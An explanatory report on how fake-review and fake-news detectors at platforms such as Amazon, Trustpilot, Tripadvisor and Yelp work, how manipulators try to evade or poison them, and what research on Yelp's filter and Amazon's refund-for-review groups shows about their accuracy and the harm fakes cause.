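# Fake-news and fake-review detectors as targets for manipulation

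## How fake-news and fake-review detectors work, and what a manipulator gains

Online platforms use fake-review and fake-news detectors to decide whether a customer review, a post or a factual claim is genuine. The term "detector" here covers the software, the written rules, reports from users and the staff who settle hard cases. The detector's verdict determines whether the platform shows an item, removes it, adds a warning or shows it to fewer people. The software part, called the classifier, gives each item a score or a label such as "fake" or "genuine".

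Those verdicts are worth money and sometimes votes, so people try to change them. Some are sellers who want a better star rating than their product would earn, and others are propagandists with a false claim to spread. Sellers often use a review broker, a business that sells fake reviews or recruits people to post them. *Five Stars Only* (Osborne, 2026), a paper for the Canadian Anti-Monopoly Project, describes a black market that operates openly, often on Facebook, where sellers offer free products or commissions in return for five-star reviews.

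### What counts as fake

Under British law, a fake review is one that "purports to be, but is not, based on a person's genuine experience", according to *Fake reviews* (2025), guidance from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority. A review is not fake just because a trader dislikes it, and someone who received the product as a gift, or cut a hotel stay short because they felt unsafe, can still write a genuine one. The American rule, reprinted in the Federal Trade Commission's *Warning Letter* (2025), covers reviewers who do not exist, who never used the product, or who misreport their experience with it.

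Definitions of a fake review vary slightly. The travel site Tripadvisor counts any knowingly biased or second-hand review submitted to manipulate a business's reputation, which can include a five-star review from a waiter's cousin. Under the British definition, payment alone does not make a review fake, although hiding the payment is illegal. Machine authorship alone does not make a review fake either. In NBC DFW's *Here's how many fake reviews Tripadvisor found on its website in 2024*, Becky Foley, Tripadvisor's head of trust and safety, calls it a myth that AI-written reviews are mostly fake. She says most come from ordinary travellers polishing their prose, but Tripadvisor removes them anyway.

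Misinformation is a false or misleading claim, whether or not the person who shares it believes it. "Fake news" usually means deliberate misinformation, a made-up claim presented as a news report. Detecting it takes different evidence from detecting fake reviews. A review is fake because of how it was produced, and the shop that sold the product has a record of who bought it. A news claim has to be checked against events in the world, and the evidence for that lies outside the platform and may not exist yet when the claim starts to spread.

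### From submission to verdict

In a hypothetical case, a kettle seller pays a broker for a five-star review, and a three-week-old account posts it. A classifier checks the review before any shopper sees it. According to Amazon's *Behind the scenes*, the company analyses all reviews before posting them. Trustpilot, a Danish site for reviews of businesses, also screens every review before it becomes visible.

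One source of evidence is the review's text, such as stock phrases, exaggerated praise, and little detail about the product. For the Department for Business and Trade's *Fake online reviews research* (2023), the consultancy Alma Economics trained a classifier on reviews known to be fake because they came from private Facebook groups where sellers bought them, then ran it on 2.1 million reviews from nine shopping sites popular in Britain. The wording of a review helped less than it once had, because people who write fakes have learned to write like genuine reviewers.

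Account behaviour is harder to imitate. Google's *A look at how we tackle fake and fraudulent contributed content* describes a new account in Bangkok that suddenly posts bad reviews of car dealers in Mexico City and one-star restaurant ratings in Chicago. Behaviour over a longer period also helps detection. *How machine learning keeps contributed content helpful* (Pritchett, 2024) describes a Google model that checks daily for the same review on several businesses, or a sudden burst of one-star or five-star ratings at one of them.

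Detectors also use the links between accounts. Alma Economics found that products with fake reviews had more reviewers in common than products with only genuine ones, and that this predicted fake reviews better than their content did, probably because a small group of people writes most of them. Amazon analyses such links with graph neural networks, models that take in a whole web of accounts and products rather than a single review.

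The platform can also compare a new review with known fakes. Tripadvisor's investigators pose as brokers. According to Foley, when a recruit posts a first paid review, the company has hundreds of data points about that person and can look for their earlier reviews.

The classifier uses all this to compute a score. Engineers have trained it on past reviews with known or presumed labels, and it gives high scores to items that resemble the fakes. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and the platform sets two thresholds: it automatically removes anything above 0.95 and sends anything between 0.70 and 0.95 to an investigator. The kettle review scores 0.83, so an investigator checks it. Amazon uses a broadly similar process. It blocks a review when it is confident the review is fake and asks investigators for more evidence when it only suspects a fake. Tripadvisor (2025) reports that of 31.1 million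 reviews in 2024, 87.8% passed the automated check, 7.3% failed it and 4.9% went to moderators. Moderators eventually handled 13.5%, because some reviews came back for a check after posting.

If the investigator decides against the review, the platform removes it and may act against the people behind it. Amazon closes accounts, withholds payments and sues brokers. Tripadvisor lowers a business's ranking for a year and puts a red badge on the listings of repeat offenders. The CMA also expects platforms to correct the star rating, because a rating that includes the removed fakes still misleads people.

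A verdict can still change if the author of a removed review objects, or if readers or businesses object to one that stayed up. Tripadvisor's members disputed 244,000 reviews in 2024, and the company removed 28% of them.

Platforms handle news posts in a similar way, but with worse evidence. Suppose a post claims, two days before an election, that a polling place has moved. The account is new, forty others published the same sentence within minutes, and several users have reported it. The platform can compare the claim with ones that fact-checkers have already rated false, but this claim is new and matches none of them. The platform might show the post to fewer people based on the detector's score alone while a fact-checker calls the election office. Afterwards it can label the post, remove it or restore its reach. If the polling place did move, the platform has held back information voters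 needed, and an appeal that takes three days would end after the election.

### Precision, recall and base rates

A detector can err by letting a fake through (a false negative) or by marking a genuine item as fake (a false positive). Recall is the share of all fakes that the detector catches. Precision is the share of the items it marks as fake that really are fake.

An invented example shows how the two can differ. A platform receives 1,000,000 reviews, 10% of them fake. Its detector catches 90% of the fakes and wrongly flags 2% of the genuine reviews.

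- Of the 100,000 fakes it removes 90,000 and misses 10,000.
- Of the 900,000 genuine reviews it removes 18,000.
- Precision is 90,000 out of 108,000 removals, or 83%.

The detector wrongly removes only 2% of genuine reviews, but one removal in six is still wrong because genuine reviews far outnumber fakes. The share of wrong removals rises with a lower base rate, which is the proportion of all reviews that are fake. If only 1% of the million reviews were fake, the same detector would remove 9,000 fakes and 19,800 genuine reviews, and precision would fall to 31%.

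Lowering the threshold catches more fakes but also deletes more honest reviews. The CMA warns in its guidance that removing a genuine negative review may mislead shoppers as much as publishing a fake positive one.

### What Trustpilot's removal figures can and cannot show

Platforms publish removal counts but seldom precision or recall. Trustpilot (2026) announced in November that it had removed 7.8 million fake reviews in 2025. NewsIreland.EU's *Trustpilot removes 7.8 million fake reviews* (2026) puts the total submitted at 70 million, so the company judged more than one review in ten to be fake. Business Quarter's *AI discovery increases scrutiny of review integrity* (2026) gives the share of removals made by software, and TechInformed gives the figures for 2024.

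| Trustpilot | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews received | 61 million | 70 million |
| Fake reviews removed | 4.5 million | 7.8 million |
| Removals as a share of reviews received | 7.4% | 11% |
| Share of removals made by software | 90% | 91% |

Removals rose by 73% while submissions rose by about 15%. The table doesn't show whether Trustpilot's detector improved, more people posted fakes, or the company deleted more honest reviews by mistake. When the removal share rose from 6.1% to 7.4% the year before, the company took it as a sign of better technology, according to SalesTechStar's *Trustpilot Trust Report*. That may be right, but Trustpilot has also warned that manipulators are using AI to produce more fakes, which would raise the count even if the detector had not improved.

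Calculating recall requires the number of fakes submitted, including those that nobody noticed, and nobody has that number. The press release's count of 7.8 million removals is therefore not enough to establish recall. Even if every removal was correct, recall would be about 90% if people submitted 8.7 million fakes and 50% if they submitted 15.6 million.

The share of removals made by software is also a poor guide to recall, because it excludes fakes that both software and staff missed. A company could raise the share to 100% by dismissing its specialists, but recall would probably fall.

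Policy changes also affect the counts. Tripadvisor detected more than twice as many fakes in 2024 as in 2022. Foley said this did not mean that the number of fakes on the site had doubled, because the company had become stricter about reviews written for a reward and had improved its detection. Amazon claims that over 99% of the products its customers view have only authentic reviews, but it does not explain how it knows. If the claim rests on Amazon's own detector, any fake that the detector missed counts as authentic.

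Outsiders have only partial data on how many fake reviews detectors catch. Rijo (2026), in *Google Maps businesses lose 1.95% of new reviews in 7 days*, reports deletions across 2.7 million reviews, but this count cannot include reviews that Google blocked before they appeared. Samantaray (2026), in *New ways we're protecting businesses on Maps*, reports that Google blocked or removed over 292 million reviews in 2025, compared with just over a billion published. Alma Economics came closer to measuring the total number of fakes, estimating that 11% to 15% of reviews in three common product categories were fake. However, those reviews were on shopping sites, and the estimate depends on a classifier that makes errors of its own.

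Planting fake reviews and counting how many stay published is a more reliable way to measure what a detector misses than checking a sample of published reviews by hand. Alma Economics cites research in which even trained people could not reliably tell fake reviews from genuine ones. The British consumer group Which? planted fakes on a small scale when it bought reviews for Trustpilot through a broker.

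### What manipulators want from a detector

The most familiar aim is to pass off a fake as real, as the kettle seller tries to do with the false five-star rating. Tripadvisor's figures suggest that most such fakes come from people connected to the business, whose "boosting" made up 54% of the fakes it found in 2024. Only 4.8% were paid reviews. Manipulators also use inauthentic engagement, meaning likes, comments, views or follows bought from accounts that do not express a real person's interest. A ranking system that counts these as signs of popularity will show the item to more people.

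A manipulator may instead want the platform to suppress genuine content. A business can report a truthful one-star review as fake, and a political group can organise mass reports against an accurate post. Businesses flagged 601,000 reviews to Trustpilot in 2024, while consumers flagged 92,000. The imbalance shows that businesses have a stronger motive to report reviews, though many of their complaints were surely justified. The CMA tells platforms not to take down a genuine review just because the trader objects to it.

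Manipulators can also attack the detector's capacity or its reputation. Capacity is limited mainly by human attention. Trustpilot has a little over 200 specialists for complex cases. If they made the 9% of removals that software did not, each removed roughly 3,500 reviews in 2025, not counting those they examined and left up. A flood of fakes or false reports uses up their time. It can also trigger emergency measures that affect real customers. When fake reviews suddenly pour in, Google now temporarily pauses all new reviews on the business's profile, including genuine ones. Attacking the detector's reputation doesn't require a flood. A propagandist who convinces an audience that the fact-checkers are partisan doesn't need to avoid the warning label, because that audience will ignore it.

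Google reports that some scammers post false one-star reviews of businesses and then demand payment to take them down. The reviews need to stay up only until the owner pays.

Security researchers classify attacks by method as well as by aim, and the two recurring methods in this field are evasion and poisoning. Evasion means changing a fake item, or the account behind it, so that the detector passes it, for example by rewording a fake review. Poisoning means corrupting the data, ratings or evidence that the detector bases its verdicts on. Filing thousands of false reports against honest reviewers is poisoning if the platform uses those reports to train its next classifier, and the damage then extends to reviews the attacker never touched. The US standards agency NIST (2025) includes both terms in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. An OECD summary of that taxonomy sorts attackers'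 goals by whether they violate integrity (the system gives wrong answers), availability (it stops being usable) or privacy. Passing off fakes and suppressing genuine items are attacks on integrity, and exhausting the moderators is an attack on availability.

Researchers usually measure evasion in the laboratory by the attack success rate, the share of items whose verdict flips after a permitted change. Poisoning is harder to measure. It can also happen unintentionally, because each fake the detector misses may enter the next training set labeled "genuine".

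### The manipulator's calculation

For a commercial manipulator, the decision to post a fake comes down to expected profit:

net gain = g × t − c − q × F

Here g is the extra income per week while the fake is visible, t is the number of weeks it stays up, c is the cost of the fake, q is the chance of a penalty and F is the size of that penalty. With the invented values g = $500, c = $300, q = 5% and F = $10,000, the expected penalty, q × F, is $500. A fake that stays up for four weeks brings in $2,000 and nets $1,200, while one that stays up for a week brings in $500 and loses $300. The seller breaks even at 1.6 weeks, or about eleven days.

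How quickly a detector catches a fake therefore matters as much as whether it catches it at all. Foley says of fakes Tripadvisor misses at first, "we'll catch it eventually", but in this example a fake caught in the fourth week has already earned back its cost.

A platform can also try to change the other terms. Google says it pursues click farms, which produce fake ratings in bulk, to make fake content expensive to post, which raises c. Lawsuits and fines raise q and F. In the United States, a court can impose up to $53,088 per violation.

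High recall does not always deter manipulators. Suppose that a detector blocks 90% of fakes before they appear and that the rest stay up for four weeks. The average fake is then visible for 0.4 weeks and earns $200. At the costs and penalties above, the seller loses $600 per attempt. But suppose a fake costs $10 to produce and the manipulator works from a country where they will never be penalized. They then make an average profit of $190 per attempt, so it makes sense to try again after being blocked.

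The gain is also uncertain. In an experiment with 4,900 British shoppers, Alma Economics found that well-written fake reviews made people 3.1% more likely to buy a product, and 9.2% more likely when it cost over £80, while clumsy fakes made them 5.3% less likely. A George Mason University study, reported in Scripps News' *Why fake positive reviews may hurt businesses more than help* (2026), suggests that businesses using fake praise can damage their reputation and lose customers' trust. For these sellers, g may be negative whether or not the detector catches the fakes.

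The formula fits propaganda less well, because a political gain can't be measured in money per week and can come entirely on one day. For example, a false report that a polling place has moved only has to last until the polls close.

### What people lose when detectors fail

Akesson, Hahn and colleagues (2023) ran the most direct test of what buyers lose to fake reviews in *The Impact of Fake Reviews on Demand and Welfare*. They asked 10,000 people in the UK to choose one of five equally priced products on a site resembling Amazon, including one that Which? had tested and labelled "Don't Buy". Inflating that product's star rating raised the share of people who chose it by 5.8 percentage points, an increase of 55%, and adding fake written reviews raised it by about 6 points more. The researchers valued the loss to buyers at about $0.12 for every dollar spent. Frequent online shoppers were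 more susceptible, which suggests that people don't learn to resist fake reviews just by shopping more. A warning with tips on spotting fakes cut the loss by 44%, but more than half of it remained.

Alma Economics estimated that fake review text causes £50 million to £312 million of harm a year across Britain, excluding services and inflated star ratings.

Some of the harm is physical, which is the plainest reason to treat these detectors as safety systems. Which? has found that products with fake reviews are often of very poor quality and at worst unsafe. One consumer told Which? that a digital thermometer boosted by fake reviews had left them unable to tell whether they had a symptom of Covid-19. Readers of false health claims run similar risks. False voting information can keep people from voting, and Google has restricted public edits to the addresses and phone numbers of voting sites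 on its maps for fear of election misinformation. Fakes can also have effects beyond the site that published them. In a Trustpilot-commissioned study of 804,491 AI-generated answers about brands, Trustpilot appeared as a reference at least twice as often as the next review site, so a fake review that goes undetected there may influence a chatbot's advice to someone who never visits the site.

### Classifiers whose subjects react

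People can see which of their reviews and news stories a detector removes, and those with money at stake adjust. Alma Economics observed that text signals have become less useful as a result. A detector's recall on a collection of old fakes is therefore likely to overstate its recall on new ones, and the gap will be widest where fakes earn the most money. Many other classifiers do not have this problem because the things they judge do not respond to them. For example, a tumour detector's accuracy on last year's scans is a fair guide to next year's accuracy as long as the patients and scanners stay much the same.

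This is also why platforms keep their methods secret. Google says it rarely describes its techniques publicly, to avoid tipping off scammers, and Amazon argues that outside critics misjudge reviews because they cannot see the account data. Both points are reasonable, but the secrecy means the public must rely on the platforms' own word for how many fakes they miss and how many honest reviews they remove.

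## Yelp: a secret review filter studied from outside

Yelp, an American review site for local businesses, also keeps its detection method secret, but it leaves most of the reviews it rejects public. Its classifier, which the company calls recommendation software, sorts reviews into "recommended" and "not recommended". Recommended reviews appear on the business's main page. The others are on a separate page, linked from the bottom of the main one, and don't count toward the star rating. Researchers can therefore compare the two groups, which they can't do on a site that deletes the reviews it rejects.

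Yelp's software can hide a review that doesn't look fake. *Auditing Yelp's Business Ranking and Review Recommendation Through the Lens of Fairness* (Singhal, Pacheco and colleagues, 2023) lists four factors that Yelp considers: conflicts of interest, whether someone solicited the review, reliability and usefulness. A vague but honest review by a stranger could fail on the last two.

According to Yelp's 2025 Trust & Safety Report, released in early 2026, the software uses hundreds of signals, and no employee can override its decisions for an individual business. Staff separately remove reviews that break the site's rules. The 2024 figures come from Yelp's previous annual report (2025).

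| Yelp | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews contributed | 21 million | 22 million |
| Recommended | 78% | 70% |
| Not recommended | 18% | 17% |
| Removed by staff | 3% | 11% |
| Removed by their authors | 2% | 2% |

The software hid about the same share of reviews in both years, so the drop in recommended reviews doesn't point to a stricter filter. Removals by staff rose, and these include all the reviews on any account that Yelp closes. Yelp closed over 1.3 million accounts in 2025, more than twice as many as in 2024, and about 890,000 of them belonged to scammers posing as airline phone support. If each of those scam accounts had posted two reviews, they would explain nearly all of the rise in removals.

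In 2024 Yelp was also using large language models to flag inappropriate reviews for its moderators, such as those with threats or hate speech. In 2025 it added several AI tools to detect machine-written reviews, and its systems filtered out nearly 500,000 suspected ones, about 2% of the year's total. Yelp bans machine-written reviews even if the customer's experience was real, so that figure may include reviews from real customers.

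### Imitating the filter

Mukherjee, Venkataraman and colleagues (2013), in *What Yelp Fake Review Filter Might Be Doing?*, tried to work out how Yelp's filter operated from which reviews it hid. They collected 64,195 reviews of 85 hotels and 130 restaurants in the Chicago area. Yelp had hidden about 14% of these reviews, and the researchers trained classifiers to predict which ones.

They started with a technique that had worked well in the laboratory. In 2011 Ott and colleagues had paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, $1 per review to write 400 flattering reviews of 20 Chicago hotels. They mixed these with 400 five-star Tripadvisor reviews of the same hotels. A classifier that used only words and pairs of neighbouring words distinguished the paid reviews from the Tripadvisor ones with 89.6% accuracy.

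On Yelp, the same technique agreed with the filter on only 67.8% of restaurant reviews and 64.4% of hotel reviews. Guessing would have scored 50%, because the researchers tested on equal numbers of hidden and visible reviews. Using only four- and five-star reviews of popular hotels, to match the earlier experiment more closely, raised the hotel figure to just 67.6%. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained a classifier on the paid workers' fakes, it scored between 53% and 55% on Yelp reviews, barely better than guessing.

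To find out why, they compared how often each word appeared in fake and genuine reviews, treating Yelp's hidden reviews as fake. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of word frequencies is from another:

KL(F‖N) = Σ F(w) × log₂(F(w) / N(w))

Here F(w) is the frequency of the word w in the fake reviews, N(w) is its frequency in the genuine ones, and the sum runs over all words. A word adds most to the total if it is common in the fake reviews and rare in the genuine ones. Swapping F and N gives a second number, which is large when genuine reviewers use words that the fakers rarely use.

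For the paid workers' reviews, the two numbers were nearly equal, at 1.01 and 1.10. The workers overused some words and underused others, which gave the classifier many words to use in identifying their reviews. For Yelp's hotels, the numbers were 2.23 and 0.39. The hidden reviews used most words about as often as the visible ones, but overused a small set that included "us", "price", "feel", "nice" and "deal". Only 200 words accounted for 75% of the difference between the two numbers, compared with 20% for the paid workers. Many hidden reviews would contain few of those words, so a text classifier would have little evidence for separating them from visible reviews.

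Mukherjee and colleagues think the paid workers were bad at faking because they knew little about the hotels and had nothing to gain from being believed. They argue that people who fake reviews on Yelp know the business and want to convince, but try too hard and overuse certain words. This is plausible, but if many of the hidden reviews were honest, they would also resemble the visible ones.

Reviewers' behaviour predicted the filter's decisions much better. The researchers used five facts about each reviewer: the most reviews they had posted in one day, their share of positive ratings, the average length of their reviews, how far their ratings were from other customers', and how much their reviews repeated one another. Predictions based on these alone matched Yelp's decisions about 83% of the time, and adding word pairs raised this to 85% for hotels and 86% for restaurants. Three quarters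 of the people with hidden reviews had posted six or more in a day, while 90% of other reviewers had never posted more than three.

The 86% is less impressive for a realistic mix of reviews. Only one restaurant review in seven was hidden, and at that proportion the same error rates would make slightly more than half of the classifier's "hidden" predictions wrong. Yelp probably has better evidence, since Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that it may use private data such as IP addresses, click patterns and mouse movements.

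### What a star is worth, and where suspected fakes cluster

If the reviews that Yelp hides are mostly fake, they should be most common where fake reviews pay best. The economist Michael Luca estimated the payoff in *Reviews, Reputation, and Revenue* (2011) by combining Yelp ratings with restaurants' revenue records from Washington State. The data covered all Seattle restaurants from 2003 to 2009, according to Harvard Magazine's *HBS Study Finds Positive Yelp Reviews Boost Business* (2011).

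Better restaurants tend to have both higher ratings and more customers, so simply comparing revenue across ratings would not show the effect of the rating itself. To isolate that effect, Luca used Yelp's rounding of average ratings to the nearest half star. A restaurant averaging 3.74 appeared with 3.5 stars and one averaging 3.76 with 4, although their customers liked them almost equally. By comparing restaurants just above and just below such cut-offs, he estimated that one extra star raises revenue by 5% to 9%. The effect came entirely from independent restaurants, probably because diners already know what to expect from chains.

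Suppose an independent restaurant with $1 million in annual revenue has 20 reviews averaging 3.7. One more five-star review lifts the average to 3.76 and the displayed rating from 3.5 stars to 4. If half a star is worth half as much as a whole one, the review adds $25,000 to $45,000 in annual revenue. With 400 reviews, the average would barely move. The Seattle data are old, and diners now have other sources of ratings, so a star's effect on revenue could be quite different today.

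In *Fake It Till You Make It* (2013), Luca and Georgios Zervas then looked for signs that restaurants respond to this incentive. They analysed more than 316,000 reviews of Boston restaurants, about 16% of which Yelp had filtered. The filtered reviews gave more extreme ratings than the others. Restaurants with weak reputations, meaning few reviews or recent bad ones, had more suspected fakes in their favour, while chains had fewer. Restaurants that faced more competition had more suspected fakes attacking them, which suggests that some owners were trying to damage their rivals.

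These results fit the incentives well, and a filter that hid reviews at random would not have produced them. But some of the pattern could arise without fraud. When a new restaurant is struggling, loyal customers may open Yelp accounts just to praise it. Their reviews would be sincere and very positive, but the filter would probably hide them because the accounts are new.

### The cost to new reviewers

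Singhal and colleagues compared 707,658 recommended reviews with 178,747 that Yelp had not recommended. The recommended reviews came from users with a median of 24 reviews and 21 friends on the site, compared with two reviews and no friends for users whose reviews were not recommended.

The gap remained after the researchers controlled for a review's length, spelling, sentiment and estimated likelihood of being fake. Experience mattered most for reviewers who had written few reviews. In the quarter of the sample from the least prolific reviewers, each additional review a person had written was associated with 92% higher odds that their review would be recommended. The increase was 16% in the next quarter, 1.6% in the third and close to zero among the most prolific reviewers.

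This doesn't show that Yelp hides reviews because their authors have few friends. Mukherjee and colleagues left friend and review counts out of their classifier because the filter affects them. A hidden review attracts fewer friend requests, and someone whose first two reviews are hidden may never write a third. Newcomers' reviews may also be fake more often, since throwaway accounts are an obvious tool for fakers. Singhal and colleagues tried to rule this out with a text classifier that was 93% accurate on another labelled collection, but text classifiers developed elsewhere had already failed badly on Yelp.

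Many of the filter's false positives probably fall on honest people who seldom review anything. Someone might open an account only because a restaurant gave them food poisoning, and almost nobody would see their detailed, accurate warning. A business can also suffer if its customers rarely use Yelp and the filter hides their favourable reviews. In 2025 the software hid about 3.7 million reviews. If a quarter of them were genuine, more than 900,000 honest reviews had no effect on any rating.

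Trusting experienced reviewers also benefits manipulators who can maintain established accounts or pay people who already have them. Amos, Maio and colleagues repeatedly collected Yelp reviews for *Reviews in Motion* to see which ones changed category. In 1,175 cases the software reclassified a review by someone who had written several, and in 924 of those cases all of that person's reviews then had the same status. Yelp therefore seems to judge the reviewer more than the individual review, so the advantage of a trusted account may extend to everything posted from it. A fake review from such an account may also do more harm once it is visible. Luca found that diners respond more strongly to ratings from reviewers Yelp has certified as "elite".

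The filter still makes it harder to fake reviews. It probably stops a restaurant owner's cousin who signs up to post one glowing review, and it forces a review broker to spend time or money on credible accounts. But the fakes that get past it are likely to come from the best-funded manipulators, and researchers who rely on Yelp's labels will count those fakes as genuine.

### Are the hidden reviews fake?

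Mukherjee and colleagues, and Luca and Zervas in their main analysis, use the filter's verdicts as a proxy for the truth, which makes it hard to judge the filter itself. Mukherjee and colleagues concluded that Yelp was doing at least a reasonable job, partly because suspicious behaviour predicted the filter's verdicts so well. But if the filter simply hid the reviews of everyone who had ever posted six in a day, including honest tourists catching up after a holiday, behaviour would predict its verdicts perfectly and many of them would still be wrong. Mukherjee and colleagues also argued that Yelp would not have kept an ineffective filter for seven years, but Yelp may have been no better able than outsiders to count the filter's mistakes.

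Amos and colleagues, whose team included a researcher at the US Federal Trade Commission, tested Yelp's labels in 2020. They returned to businesses whose reviews Mukherjee and colleagues had collected in 2012 and checked whether Yelp still labeled those reviews the same way.

| | Recommended in 2020 | Not recommended in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| **Recommended in 2012** | 56,048 | 2,249 |
| **Not recommended in 2012** | 3,566 | 5,059 |

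By 2020, Yelp was recommending 41.3% of the reviews it had hidden in 2012, but hiding only 3.9% of those it had recommended. If the 2020 verdicts were all correct, the 2012 filter had a precision of 59% and a recall of 69%.

Those are not reliable estimates of its real performance. The table leaves out reviews that disappeared between the two dates, and if Yelp had deleted the most blatant fakes by then, the true precision in 2012 was higher. A later verdict is also not always more accurate. The software may have promoted a review only because its author had become more active, which a patient faker could do too. In a separate set of Chicago reviews, Amos and colleagues saw some change category up to five times in eleven months, so some of those verdicts must have been wrong.

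Even so, the reversals cast doubt on the earlier experiments. If the 2020 verdicts were correct, a perfect fake-review detector tested on equal numbers of hidden and visible reviews from 2012 would have agreed with Yelp's labels only about 77% of the time. Bad labels, rather than clever fakers, could then explain part of the text classifiers' fall from 90% to 68%. The behavioural classifier's 86% is above the 77% expected of a perfect detector, so it would have been reproducing some of Yelp's mistakes.

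A better test needs fakes that someone has identified without using the filter. Luca and Zervas had a small set from a sting operation Yelp ran to catch businesses soliciting fake reviews. The data on those businesses supported their main findings, which makes it less likely that the filter's bias alone explains the link between fraud and incentives. Yelp still collects such evidence. In 2025 it put public warnings on 128 business pages after finding offers of payment or other rewards for reviews, and closed nearly 2,000 accounts linked to review-exchange rings or other suspicious reviewing. Checking how many of those accounts' reviews the software had already hidden would give at least a rough measure of its recall on known fakes.

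### How much should Yelp reveal?

Google's reason for secrecy, that disclosure would tip off scammers, also applies to Yelp. Fakers can easily change how often they post and how much they repeat themselves, and private signals such as click patterns may work only because fakers don't think to disguise them. Publishing the exact thresholds would help brokers more than honest reviewers, most of whom will never study a filter before writing a review.

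Secrecy only partly protects the filter, though. Mukherjee and colleagues learned a good deal about it from public data, and any manipulator can check whether a fake review was hidden, because hidden reviews stay readable.

One reason for outsiders to study Yelp's filter is that the company has a conflict of interest, since it makes its money from the businesses whose reviews it sorts. According to *Yelp Metrics as of September 30, 2026* (Yelp, 2026), businesses paid to advertise an average of 509,000 locations a month in the third quarter. Some owners have long accused Yelp of hiding praise for businesses that refuse to buy advertising. Yelp denies this and says its employees cannot override the software, but outsiders have to take that on trust. An auditor with access to the advertising records could compare each business's hidden reviews before and after it started or stopped paying.

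Outside researchers have had much less information. The dataset that Yelp releases for academic use contains only recommended reviews, so Singhal and colleagues had to collect the hidden ones from the site. For ethical reasons, they did not create accounts or post test reviews, which meant they could only look for correlations in what Yelp had already published.

Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X, publishes its scoring code. Publishing Yelp's code would probably be a mistake, because manipulators could learn from it which behaviour to avoid, while outsiders without the private account data still could not check individual verdicts. Yelp could, however, publish data on its filter's errors without revealing the signals the filter uses. It could let independent auditors examine a random sample of hidden reviews together with the account data, and publish how many they judged genuine.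 It could also report each year how many verdicts it had reversed and how long the honest reviewers had waited.

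## Amazon and Apple's App Store: what fakes earn before they are removed

Many Amazon sellers recruit reviewers in private Facebook groups. For *The Market for Fake Reviews* (2022), Sherry He, Brett Hollenbeck and Davide Proserpio sent research assistants into those groups to record which products sellers wanted reviews for and when. This let them start from the purchase of reviews, whereas researchers studying Yelp had to infer which hidden reviews were fake. The paper is also the first chapter of He's thesis, *Essays on Platform Policies, Ratings and Innovation* (2023).

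### The refund-for-review trade

A seller posts a picture of a product in the group and asks for reviews. A member buys the product on Amazon and gives it five stars, and the seller then refunds the price through PayPal. Most sellers also cover the sales tax and PayPal's fee. For about 15% of the products, sellers also paid a commission, which averaged $6.24. Sellers wanted only reviewers in the United States who had an Amazon account and had written reviews before, and they encouraged long reviews with photos.

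A text classifier has few clues that a review written in exchange for a refund is fake, because the reviewers are real people writing in their own words about products they received, although many never use the product or even open the box. A shop's sales records normally help to expose fakes, but here they support the false review, and Amazon marks it "Verified Purchase". The refund and the private messages that arrange it are outside Amazon's systems.

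Some sellers openly give products away in return for reviews. Those reviewers usually disclose the gift and can choose any rating, whereas the Facebook recruits get their money back only if they give five stars.

Between late March and October 2020, the researchers found about 23 active groups a day. On average, each had around 16,000 members and received 568 requests for reviews a day. Facebook sometimes deleted groups, but new ones soon appeared. In an article that the American Association for Physician Leadership reprinted as *How Fake Customer Reviews Do and Don't Work*, the researchers estimated that as many as 4.5 million sellers had used the groups in a year. This estimate is probably far too high. At the observed rate, the groups would receive about 4.8 million requests a year, so nearly every request would have to come from a different seller, but according to the thesis, the same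 sellers appear in several groups.

### What one fake review costs

A seller who refunds a reviewer gets most of the money back, because the purchase also counts as a sale. The remaining cost is the product itself plus the tax and fees:

cost of one fake = production cost + price × (sales tax + PayPal fee + Amazon's commission)

He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio put sales tax at 6.56%, PayPal's fee at 2.9% and Amazon's commission at 8% or 15%, depending on the category. Suppose a kettle sells for $25, costs $15 to make and is in an 8% category. One fake review costs the seller about $19.40. Each extra sale to an ordinary customer earns $8, so the seller recovers the cost of the review after 2.4 extra sales. If the kettle cost $20 to make, the review would cost about $24.40 and each sale would earn only $3, so the seller would need 8.1 extra sales.

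In general, the number of extra sales needed in an 8% category is

(1.175 − m) / (m − 0.08)

where m is the seller's margin before commission, as a share of the price. At a given price, fakes therefore pay best for products that are cheap to make. The researchers think that many cheap imports have such large margins that about one extra sale is enough.

The costs also explain why the researchers saw nobody buying one-star reviews of a competitor's product. The attacker would have to refund reviewers the full price without receiving any of the revenue, and customers put off by the reviews might buy from a third seller.

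### What happened to ratings and sales

From October 2019 to June 2020, the assistants identified about 1,500 products whose sellers were recruiting reviewers. The researchers then tracked those products' ratings, reviews, prices and sales ranks on Amazon. (The best-selling product in a category has a sales rank of 1, so a lower number is better.)

Few of these products were new or badly rated. When recruiting began, they averaged 4.4 stars, compared with 4.2 for competing products in the same search results, although earlier campaigns may have inflated some of the ratings. Only 94 were in their first month on Amazon at that point. Half of the campaigns lasted six days or less.

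Once recruiting started, the average rating in new reviews rose from 4.3 stars to a peak of 4.5, and the number of new reviews per week nearly doubled. Estimated sales rose from about 16 units a week to 20. The higher ratings disappeared within two to four weeks, but products kept a better position in Amazon's search results for much longer.

These changes overstate what the fakes achieved, since some of the extra sales were the recruits' own purchases and many sellers also cut prices and bought more advertising at the same time. To isolate the effect of the fakes, the researchers used Amazon's deletion of a very large number of reviews in mid-March 2020, which it carried out without its usual delay. Sellers who happened to start recruiting around then got little or no increase in reviews. The researchers compared 48 of these sellers' products with 987 similar ones whose sellers had recruited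 at other times.

The unlucky products' sales rank worsened by about 22%, probably because sellers tend to buy reviews when sales are already falling. The other products' rank improved by about 16%, which is a 31% improvement on what would have happened without the fakes. Prices, coupons and advertising didn't differ significantly between the groups.

This is good evidence that fake reviews raise sales, but 48 products is a small comparison group. The deletions also coincided with the first Covid-19 lockdowns. The researchers adjusted for changes that affected all products in the same week, but the lockdowns could have changed demand for some products more than others.

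### After the buying stopped

He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio found that ratings and sales began to fall soon after sellers stopped recruiting fake reviewers, and average ratings ended up lower than before the recruiting began. The share of one-star reviews rose by about 70%. Among products that had been on Amazon for less than 60 days, more than a fifth of new ratings were one-star two months after the campaign. Some economists had suggested that fake reviews could work like advertising, getting a good new product noticed so that satisfied customers would then keep its rating high, but the study found little sign of this.

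One-star ratings are an imperfect measure of harm because some customers may give one star to a mediocre product just to lower an inflated average, though even they had expected something better. The researchers also trained a classifier to distinguish one-star reviews written before the campaigns from those written after. Words about breakage and wasted money were more typical of the later reviews, but the classifier was only 61% to 75% accurate, depending on its settings.

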